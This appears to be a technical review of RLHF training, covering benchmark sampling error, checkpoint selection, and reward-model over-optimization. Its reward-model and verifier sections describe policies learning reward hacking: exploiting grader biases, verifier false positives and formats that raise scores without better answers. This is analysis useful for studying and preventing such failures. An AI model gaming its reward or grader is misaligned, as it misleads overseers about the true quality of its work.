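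$$S \approx B \ln(10)\, f(1-f)\,(A-R_0).$$

With the values from the example run, $S$ is about 40 points per tenfold increase when $f$ is one half, but 7.6 points when $f$ is 5% or 95%. A shallow slope on a logarithmic axis can therefore mean either that the policy has barely started learning or that it has almost finished.

The chess team could estimate the ceiling only for their models with 20 million parameters, whose runs were long enough to level off. These ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved and were higher for models with better pretraining. Estimating the ceiling for larger models would have taken roughly ten times as much compute per run. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models levelled off quickly because few unsolved puzzles were left. The same effect may limit gains on GSM8K in the Zhipu experiments, where the SFT model already solved about 85% of the problems.

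Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the two formulas directly. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and a verifier, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 programming tasks. They fitted both formulas to the results up to step 200, then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. (Each of their steps is a round of rollouts on 512 prompts, which probably contains four gradient updates, so 200 of them would be about 800 steps as counted elsewhere.)

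Up to step 200, both formulas fitted very well and were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the policy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear prediction. The policy that also trained on programming levelled off, and the saturating formula predicted its average score better. The two policies had the same model and training recipe and nearly the same data, and the quality of the early fits did not show which would level off. Predictions were also more reliable for mathematics benchmarks than for programming and planning, so a curve that is predictable on one kind of test may not be on another.

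This makes slight flattening hard to interpret. ByteDance's baseline was flat for one doubling, from step 2,000 to step 4,000. On Zhipu's three main reasoning benchmarks, RLHF gained about five points in total. If that gain followed a curve as steep as the example, the doubling that takes a policy from 70% to 90% of its eventual gain would add one point, and the next doubling would add less than half a point. A benchmark must be precise to well under a point to detect either gain.

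### Small benchmarks have large sampling errors

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a policy answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 500 questions and a score of 50%, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a 95% range extends about 4.4 points either way. With 198 questions and a score of 30%, the standard error is 3.3 points and the range extends about 6.4. These are the sizes of MATH-500, a common version of the MATH benchmark, and GPQA Diamond, the most widely used part of GPQA. Hou and colleagues do not state how many GPQA questions they used, and their table of final scores has no error bars.

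The standard error is larger still for the difference between two scores. If two policies were tested on separate sets of questions of the same size, it would be 3.2 points with 500 questions per set and 4.6 points with 198. A gain of one to three points would be smaller than one standard error in both cases.

Policies normally answer the same questions, however, and a paired comparison makes use of this. Questions that both policies get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. If the newer policy solves $g$ questions that the older one missed, and misses $l$ that the older one solved, the standard error of the difference is

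$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(g+l) - \frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose that, out of 500 questions, the newer policy gets 20 right that the older one missed, and misses 10 that the older one got right. Its score is two points higher, with a standard error of 1.1 points if the comparison is paired and 3.2 if it is not. Even with pairing, the gain is slightly under two standard errors, the usual threshold. If the two policies keep disagreeing on 6% of questions, detecting a one-point gain at that threshold takes about 2,400 questions with pairing and about 20,000 without it.

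Pairing requires the results for each question, but published tables usually contain only totals. Sampling several answers per question also reduces the error. Khatri and colleagues tested their policies on 1,000 held-out problems with 16 answers to each, which keeps the random error from sampling answers below about 0.4 points on that fixed set. The Zhipu evaluations used greedy decoding, which gives one answer per question, so a single run has no repeated answers to average.

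Random variation between training runs adds to this. Khatri and colleagues ran one recipe three times and found that the estimated ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points either way. They treat two points as the margin of error. The largest difference between PPO and GRPO in the Zhipu averages is 0.3 points, much smaller than such a margin.

All eight policies that Hou and colleagues trained beat the SFT model on GPQA and on MATH, where they gained 3.2 to 5.3 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, although all eight comparisons share one score for the SFT model, and an unluckily low score would inflate every gain. The early improvement is therefore believable, but a late gain of half a point could easily go unnoticed.

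### Averaged runs and selected checkpoints

Zhipu's averaged accuracy curves can also mislead if the averaged runs learned at different speeds. They probably did, because the training reward rose faster when the policy sampled more responses per prompt.

Two hypothetical runs follow the saturating formula with $B = 2$, and each will eventually gain four points. One reaches its midpoint at step 100 and the other at step 800.

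| Step | Gain of the fast run | Gain of the slow run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 400 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 800 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,560 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The slow run made nearly all of its progress after step 200, but the mean gains 1.7 points in the first 200 steps and only 1.9 in the next 1,360, so the recipe appears to stop working early. Separate curves for each setting would show whether the mean hid similar slow progress at Zhipu. The eight final averages lie within two points of each other, which suggests that any such differences between settings had become small by the end, but these scores can't show whether some policies were still improving.

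Choosing the best checkpoint causes a different distortion by inflating the reported score. Shen and colleagues at ByteDance reported the best of 40 checkpoints for both the baseline and their improved recipe, and they used the same test set, V1.0, to choose each checkpoint and report its score. If 40 checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score exceeds the true level by about 2.2 standard deviations on average. The real excess is smaller because neighboring checkpoints are similar and answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated. With the equivalent of ten independent checkpoints, it would be about 1.5 standard deviations. If the random error of each score were half a point, the excess would be roughly 0.8 to 1.1 points, compared with the improved recipe's 1.1-point gain.

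Choosing the maximum inflates both policies' scores, but the inflation cancels only if both have a similar number of checkpoints near their best. The baseline was flat from step 2,000, which gave it about twenty chances at a lucky score. A policy that is still improving at step 4,000 has only a few checkpoints close to its peak. Choosing the maximum therefore tends to favor the policy that has levelled off, and may slightly understate the gain over the baseline. It also hides any decline, because the results table lists a policy that peaks at step 3,500 and then gets worse with its peak score.

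Shen and colleagues partly address the problem by taking the checkpoints they had chosen on V1.0 and comparing them again on V2.0, a second test set with harder questions. The improved recipe led by 1.2 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger one, against 1.1 for both on V1.0. If the lead had come from lucky choices, it should have shrunk on new questions. The check is incomplete because the two sets share some prompts, and luck on those would carry over. Human raters, who judged answers to prompts from a newly added subset, also preferred the improved version of the larger model, which scored 67.6 overall against 64.4 (p = 0.01).

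These checks support the claim that one recipe is better than the other. The V2.0 scores come from a single chosen checkpoint per policy, so they can't be used to tell whether the baseline's curve was really flat between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

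## Errors in the reward model

The rising reward and flat accuracy at Zhipu may be a case of over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

### How overrated answers spread

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so it overrates some answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies language models as graders, treats the score as a sum:

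$$r = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon.$$

The noise $\epsilon$ varies at random, while the bias $B$ depends on features of the answer, such as length, flattery or an assurance that the answer is correct.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from best-of-N sampling, using the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the answer the reward model scored highest was "A sponge". With a hundred, it was a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris, which scored almost four times as high. A larger sample contains more good answers, but also more answers that the reward model badly overrates.

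Policy training makes the same kind of selection gradually. If a rollout scores above the average for its prompt because it contains a feature that the reward model overrates, the update makes similar answers more likely. The next round of rollouts then contains more of them, and they are rewarded again.

The exact solution of the RLHF objective, which multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, shows how much errors in the reward model can matter. Suppose an SFT model gives a plain answer 70% of the time, a good answer 29% and an overrated one 1%. The reward model scores them 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, but their true quality is 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2.

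| $1/\beta$ | Share of overrated answers | Mean reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT model) | 1% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 38% | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 93% | 0.98 | 0.23 |

Weakening the penalty at first improves both reward and quality, because good answers replace plain ones. As the penalty weakens further, overrated answers replace the good ones, and quality falls below its starting level while the reward approaches its maximum. Testing the reward model on SFT answers would hardly reveal the problem, since only 2% of random pairs would include an overrated answer.

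Random noise does less damage. If true quality and the noise are independent and normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of measured reward brings, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r_{\text{true}})}{\mathrm{Var}(r_{\text{true}}) + \mathrm{Var}(\epsilon)}$$

points of true quality. If the noise has a third of the variance of quality, 75% of the measured gain is real. Noise of this kind slows progress but can't reverse it. A constant bias can't reverse it either, because it shifts the whole curve by a fixed amount, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out. For quality to fall while the reward rises, the errors must grow as the policy moves away from the answers on which the reward model trained.

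### A formula for over-optimization

Measuring this decline precisely with human labels would be very expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as true quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then used PPO, without a KL penalty, to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on a proxy's score while tracking the gold score.

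They described the results in terms of $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The gold score after reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient). Best-of-N followed a slightly different formula, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Gao and colleagues chose that formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

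Setting the derivative of the reinforcement-learning formula to zero gives its peak:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, the peak is at $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$, a KL divergence of about 20.

| KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
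| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 8.94 | 1.11 |

As the KL divergence rises from 10 to 40, the gold score stays within 0.14 of its peak. Meanwhile $d$ doubles, and the proxy score would roughly double too, since Gao and colleagues found that it eventually grows about in proportion to $d$. A training chart would then resemble the Zhipu result, with reward rising steadily and quality almost flat.

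The curve has the same shape for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $x$ is the distance travelled as a fraction of $d^*$, then

$$\frac{R(x d^*)}{R(d^*)} = x\,(1 - \log x).$$

Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to steps and $x$ can also stand for training time. If ByteDance's baseline really peaked at step 3,000, the formula puts its gain over the SFT model at 94% of the maximum at step 2,000 and 95% at step 4,000. With a maximum gain of five points, the score would vary by only about 0.3 points between those steps. Over-optimization could therefore have begun before step 4,000 without any visible decline. This estimate is rough because ByteDance did constrain how far its policy could move, and its test does not measure a gold score.

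Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty didn't raise the peak gold score. The penalty made the gold score settle earlier, much like stopping the run early, although they warn that this result may depend on other training settings.

Larger proxy models reached higher gold scores because $\beta$ fell with size while $\alpha$ stayed nearly constant. Zhipu's larger reward model also helped, but only modestly.

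They also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher score and gained less from RLHF, as at Zhipu. It did not exploit the reward model more, since its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This supports the simpler explanation for the smaller gains of Zhipu's 200B policy, that it had less left to learn.

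The formula is a fit to data, and its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it can't describe the very start of training. The gold model also makes mistakes. On the riddle about holes and water, it scored an answer about potholes above the correct answer, "A sponge". The setup also leaves out errors in the human labels.

### What later studies changed

Direct alignment methods train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits their results, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the evidence that the gain rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for the logarithm. Both curves are nearly flat around the peak. At 25%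 beyond the peak distance, the logarithmic formula retains 97% of the maximum gain and the quadratic in $d$ retains 94%. They differ much more at twice the peak distance, where the logarithmic formula retains 61% and the quadratic retains none.

The risk of over-optimization at a given KL divergence varies between models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained policies of several sizes with an objective that encourages varied answers instead of penalizing distance from the SFT model. At similar KL divergences, the policy with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimized severely, while those with 1 and 6.9 billion did not collapse in the same way. Gao and colleagues had warned against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods, because PPO reached a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain.

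Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helps, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit, however many steps or prompts are used. Only more comparisons can raise it, and the increase is slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the logarithmic limit by 37% if every answer is relevant to every prompt, and by 84% if one in a hundred answers is relevant to a given prompt.

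Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and small Qwen models as proxies. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score it could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in $M$ explained only 57.1%. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so it is less certain that growth follows the square root than that it is slow. They tested best-of-N and a mathematical reweighting of answers but did not train a policy with reinforcement learning. PPO may need a much larger $K$ to reach the same limit.

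### High scores and worse answers at ByteDance

Shen and colleagues at ByteDance looked for over-optimization after their new prompts failed to improve the policy. They scored answers with a generative reward model, a language model that compares an answer with a reference and returns a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. For prompts without a known solution, the reference was the best of several answers from the SFT model.

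About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which would mean that the policy usually beat the reference. But when the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found a substantial portion were worse than the references. Many contained patterns that raised the score without improving the answer, and this problem became more common and more severe as the score increased.

The 90% figure alone is weak evidence of over-optimization, since a well-trained policy should beat many of its references. But ByteDance's RLHF only roughly matched the best of five SFT answers. If the references were of similar quality, an accurate grader would have scored about half of the policy's answers above 0.5. The inspection is stronger evidence, but without a count of the bad answers, we can't tell how much of the stalled progress they explain.

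Shen and colleagues used their low scores to select prompts, and they also compared how long each type of reward kept improving test results.

| Reward | Typical tasks | Test scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, such as unit tests | Coding | Rose throughout |
| Generative reward model with a correct answer | Mathematics and logic | Rose until about step 2,800 |
| Bradley-Terry model, or generative reward model with an SFT answer as reference | Creative writing and role-play | Rose until about step 2,100, then fell |

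Over-optimization would predict this order, since unit tests are harder to fool than a model's impression of a story. Verifiers also gave clearly different scores to answers with nearly identical text, while the generative model that was not given the correct answer barely separated them. This sensitivity matters a great deal for code, where a single wrong character can break a program.

However, the comparison changes the type of task along with the type of reward. ByteDance's baseline policy still had plenty of coding problems to learn to solve, whereas its role-play answers might already have been about as good as a grader can recognize. So coding scores might have kept rising for longer even if a learned reward model had graded the code.

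Hou and colleagues at Zhipu used a learned reward model for programming too, and their coding scores flattened early, while ByteDance's scores kept improving with a verifier. This is weak evidence that the type of reward caused the difference, because the two teams also used different models and prompts.

Two other details of Zhipu's study are harder to attribute to the reward model. If training steps in the two studies are comparable, a single pass over Zhipu's prompts ended while even ByteDance's weakest rewards were still improving the policy. Zhipu's policies also gained considerably less than best-of-N sampling with the same reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-N, so some of Zhipu's shortfall probably came from how the policy was trained.

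### Changing the reward on the same task

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) keeps the task the same by training only on mathematics problems while varying the verifier. Its hybrid verifiers combined fixed rules with a language model, and adding a general-purpose model improved the results of training. Fine-tuning a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters raised its precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of correct answers that it accepts) from 0.49 to 0.62 on a fixed set of answers.

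With this verifier, reward surged in long training runs without a real improvement in the policy. The verifier's precision was 0.73, so 27% of the answers it accepted were wrong, which gave the policy many errors to exploit. Differences between tasks can't explain this result. The result also shows that a verifier can do better on a fixed test and still be easy to exploit, because training changes the answers it has to grade.

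Rule-based verifiers also make mistakes. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that math-verify, a common rule-based program, agreed with the correct verdict on only 5.95% of a set of hard-to-check mathematical answers, compared with 95.24% for a large language model. When policies were trained with each kind of verifier, the choice mattered most on problems with such answers. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) also found that a more accurate verifier improved mathematical training, and warned that rejecting correct answers can teach a policy to reason inefficiently.

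*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) trained models to write code using a learned reward model, and adjusted the rewards for the estimated rates at which the reward model accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones. Accuracy on the APPS coding benchmark rose from 9.01% to 10.50% for a Qwen model and from 8.55% to 8.68% for a Llama model. These small gains are only weak evidence that reward errors weren't the main obstacle, because the models had at most about a billion parameters and a correction based on average error rates can't remove errors specific to certain kinds of answers.

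Researchers disagree about how much harm imperfect verifiers do, as the titles *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) show. *Noisy Data is Destructive* discusses earlier experiments in which policies improved substantially even though up to 40% of the rewards were flipped at random. This is plausible because the average update still favors correct answers. At a 40% flip rate, a correct answer earns the reward 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, a difference one-fifth as large as with perfect checking.

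*Noisy Data is Destructive* points out that real rule-based verifiers make the same mistake every time. If a verifier always accepts wrong answers written in a certain format, the policy earns full reward whenever it uses that format, and it may learn the format more easily than it learns to solve the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including these false positives. Experiments with random flips therefore probably understate the damage from systematic errors. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), false rejections mostly slow learning, because they deprive the policy of useful feedback.

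Open-ended tasks have no verifier to check the reward against. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used medical and scientific questions, each with a checklist of criteria. It graded the same answers with the language model that supplied the training reward and with a panel of three stronger models, which counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. Only the graders differed, so any gap between the scores comes from them. A unanimous panel is stricter than a single grader, so some gap would exist even without exploitation, but exploitation would show up as a gap that widens during training. *Rubric Dropout* makes a similar comparison with a stronger judge every 20 steps, which could show when the policy starts to exploit its grader.

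Training with a verifier instead of a learned reward model can also level off, as it did for Khatri and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues. Reward model errors can't have caused those plateaus, so a plateau alone is weak evidence of over-optimization. The decline in ByteDance's run after step 3,500, together with the bad answers that scored well, is much stronger evidence.

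## Updating the reward model during training

Zhipu trained its reward models on responses from SFT models and kept the reward models fixed while the policy moved away from those responses. If that is why the gains stopped, new labels on the policy's current answers should bring further gains. Several teams have tried this, and in 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that it cut the number of labels they needed to less than a tenth.

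### Why a fixed reward model goes out of date

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an early experiment on Atari video games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new game-playing program against it from scratch. The predicted reward kept rising while the actual game score collapsed.

Language models also drift away from the answers the labelers saw. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) reports an average answer length of 278 before PPO and 637 after, although it gives the first figure in characters and the second in tokens.

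Suppose the best answer to a question has 300 words, and both shorter and longer answers are worse. The SFT model's answers have between 100 and 200 words, so people almost always prefer the longer one. A simple reward model that can only learn whether longer is better or worse fits nearly all of these labels. It then keeps rewarding extra length at 400 and 500 words, where it makes answers worse. A few hundred labels on 400-word answers would correct this, while a million more on short answers would not.

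Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state this formally. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta)$ be the average loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs of answers from the policy $\pi$. Unlimited SFT labels lead to the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that minimize $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. Training the current policy calls for the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}$, and by definition

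$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta^\circ) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta^*).$$

In general, the two sides are equal only at the start of training, when the policy still matches the SFT model. The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgment everywhere. Given unlimited labels, a reward model flexible enough to do so would have no such gap.

When labels are limited, even a flexible reward model gets few examples of the answers that matter later. In the earlier example, only about 2% of random pairs from the SFT model include an overrated answer. Once training has raised the share of overrated answers to 38%, random pairs compare one with another kind of answer 47% of the time. A thousand labels on SFT answers would include about 20 comparisons that could expose the error, while a thousand labels on the policy's answers would include about 470.

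### Fresh labels in rounds

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, proposed a remedy called iterated online RLHF. The researchers trained the best policy they could and asked crowdworkers to compare its answers. They added these comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and then a new policy, and repeated the process. They expected the new labels to help most at the top of the score range, where the reward model had little data.

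They also ran a controlled test with 52-billion-parameter models. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset. They trained another on the same number, split evenly between the original data, answers that a reward model had selected from several samples, and answers from policies trained with RLHF, and kept all other settings the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed-data reward model, so the gain came from which answers people had compared, not from the number of comparisons. This evidence is unusually direct because people both supplied the labels and judged the results.

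The Anthropic results also suggest that fresh labels might bring smaller gains over time because good answers are harder to tell apart. The final reward model correctly predicted people's choices on 74% of held-out pairs from the original data but only 67% of pairs from the online policies. The crowdworkers' ratings also did not match the reward model's predictions for the online policies, so the new labels had not removed over-optimization.

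Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the process for four rounds. They used a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers, and much smaller models for the policy (about 410 million parameters) and the learned reward model (70 or 160 million). In each round, they collected labels on answers to 1,000 prompts and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO.

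After the first round, the policy's true score, as the large model measured it, fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. Later rounds kept it positive, even when the reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 labels, so fresh labels helped even when their number did not increase. Training on all the labels collected so far worked better still. Most of the methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

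The best results came from restarting the policy from the SFT model in each round. A policy that continued from the previous round often could not recover from earlier over-optimization, even with a better reward model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of randomness in the policy's answers, which leaves few alternatives to reward during training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises the same concern about training the policy and reward model together.

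### Gains without new labels

Ackermann and colleagues tried to get the benefit without asking for more labels. They retrained the reward model on the old comparisons but gave more weight to pairs of answers that the current policy was more likely to produce. The weight on a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

With reweighting, a pair of answers counts four times if the policy is now twice as likely as the SFT model to give each answer. On a summarization task, a policy with about one billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after three rounds with reweighting. A larger reward model both labeled the pairs and judged the summaries.

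Their method also moved the KL penalty's reference to the previous round's policy, as NVIDIA's two-round PPO recipe did. A separate set of single runs shows how much this change mattered.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| Original reward model, new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Reweighted reward model and new KL reference, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Reweighted reward model and new KL reference, three rounds | 71.7% |

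Moving the reference without changing the reward model produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The reweighting was also very mild. To reduce noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of $e^{100}$ into about 1.11. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from letting the policy move further. This can't explain the gains that Wolf and colleagues found when they restarted from the SFT model, because their penalty still measured distance from that model in every round.

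Companies also use repeated rounds in products, where it is harder to isolate the cause of a gain. *Llama 2* (2023) describes training better reward models as new batches of human preferences arrived, while also collecting more prompts. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 generations of Meta's models for chatting with AI characters. Meta retrained the reward models in each development cycle, and seven of the eight generations it released to the public increased user engagement in week-long controlled tests. But each cycle also changed the fine-tuning data, and people may spend more time with a chatbot without getting better answers from it.

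### Google DeepMind's four algorithms

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four ways of collecting and using labels. They started from a supervised fine-tuned Gemma model with nine billion parameters and used 200,000 distinct training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science. Each prompt received one label, a choice between two answers. The prompts came in 3,125 batches of 64.

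The choices came from a reward model that Google had built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair of answers, the model scored both, used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the scores into a probability of choosing the first answer, and drew a random choice with that probability.

| Algorithm | Source of the labeled answers | Updates to the reward model | Policy training |
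|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | SFT model | One fit to all the labels | Starts after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Policy from the previous round | New fit to all the labels so far, every 400 batches (25,600 labels) | Restarts from the SFT model each round |
| Online | Current policy | After every batch of 64 labels | Continues without restarting |
| Online with uncertainty-guided choice | Current policy, with a deliberate choice of which two answers to compare | After every batch of 64 labels | Continues without restarting |

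The periodic algorithm closely resembles Anthropic's iterated RLHF. Asghari and colleagues say shorter rounds work better, but each round requires training a new reward model and policy. The online algorithm avoids this retraining by adjusting the existing models slightly after each batch.

For each prompt, the online algorithm samples 16 answers from the policy and sends a random two for labeling. The uncertainty-guided version adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which predicts how likely one answer is to beat another. It sends the pair on which their predictions vary most, because comparing those two answers should be most informative.

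If all 100 networks give an answer a 90% chance of winning, the label will probably add little information. The same is true if they all predict 50%, because they agree that the two answers are evenly matched. If half predict 20% and half predict 80%, the label will show which half is closer to the truth. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the algorithm rated "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." as the least informative comparison and "positive" against "Neutral." as the most informative.

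### The collapse of online training

The policy learns from comparisons between two answers. If the reward model gives answer $Y$ a probability $p$ of beating $Y'$, the update multiplies the gradient of $\log \pi(Y\mid x)$ by $p - \tfrac12$. The algorithm applies this update to each pair in both orders, so it pushes up the probability of the answer more likely to win and pushes down the other's with equal weight. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions.

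Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online algorithms of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and returning to an earlier checkpoint avoided its effects, but both left the policy worse than their final method did. That method adds a small positive constant $\varepsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal:

$$p - \tfrac12 + \varepsilon.$$

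For example, adding $\varepsilon = 0.05$ to both signals changes them from +0.20 and −0.20 to +0.25 and −0.15 for a pair with $p = 0.7$. For a near-tie with $p = 0.52$, the signals become +0.07 and +0.03, so both answers become more likely. With $\varepsilon$ added, the policy kept improving at the original learning rate.

They do not explain what caused the collapse. One plausible cause is the downward push on losing answers. Lowering an answer's probability frees up probability for other text, which may be worse. The push also has no limit, because a log probability can fall indefinitely but can't rise above zero. This update lacks PPO's clipping, and the KL penalty's reference point moves with the policy as it drifts.

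Adding the same constant to every signal may help because the sampled answers contain only the five most probable tokens at each position. Making these tokens more likely takes probability away from all the others, which would counteract a gradual drift toward nonsense. If the answers came from the policy's full distribution, the constant would change nothing on average, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one.

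Hou and colleagues applied a similar fix with GRPO, shrinking negative rewards out of concern that negative updates could produce abnormal outputs. This made training more stable but did not raise the plateau.

### Ten times fewer labels

After each batch, Asghari and colleagues measured the policy's win rate on 1,000 prompts not used for training or tuning. The win rate is the average probability that the simulator would prefer the policy's answer to the SFT model's. The uncertainty-guided algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. The online algorithms take two gradient steps per batch, so 20,000 labels correspond to about 625 steps.

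The tenfold saving in labels does not come only from keeping the reward model up to date, because the uncertainty-guided algorithm also chooses which answers to compare. The online algorithms also sample about 32 answers for each label, compared with about four for offline training. The 32 include answers to a second batch of prompts that is used only for policy training. From each group of 16, the online algorithms train on the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest, while offline training uses random pairs. The online algorithms therefore need fewer labels, but not necessarily less computation.

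Comparing the periodic and offline algorithms best indicates what fresh labels contribute, because the two train the policy in much the same way and differ mainly in which model wrote the labeled answers. Asghari and colleagues report that the periodic algorithm, like both online ones, did much better than offline training.

The abstract also says that the method would match a billion offline labels with only a million, a thousandfold gain. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments used at most 200,000 labels. Asghari and colleagues fitted the earlier power law, $w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$, to both methods and extended the curves. Setting the two win rates equal gives the number of offline labels that would match $n$ labels of the new method:

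$$n_{\text{off}} = a_{\text{off}}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{b/b_{\text{off}}}, \qquad \frac{n_{\text{off}}}{n} \propto n^{\,b/b_{\text{off}}-1}.$$

If the gain is exactly 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million, then $50^{\,b/b_{\text{off}}-1} = 100$, and $b$ must be about 2.18 times $b_{\text{off}}$. A ratio of 2.0 would reduce the projected gain at a million labels to 500, and a ratio of 1.8 would reduce it to about 230. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiments used, with a formula that doesn't limit the win rate to anything below 100%.

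### The same model as labeler and judge

The DeepMind experiments used a simulator instead of human raters, both to label the training data and to judge which policy was better. If the simulator overrates long or confident answers, an efficient algorithm will learn to write them sooner and so win more comparisons. The experiments can therefore reveal where the learned reward model differs from the simulator, but not where the simulator differs from people.

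The simulator is also probably easier to learn from than people are. Its choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the learned reward model assumes the same formula. Real labelers have different tastes and often disagree. Asghari and colleagues argue that the simulator's preferences are complex enough for the results to carry over, because it is much larger than the models it trains. Even so, its preferences may not match those of real people.

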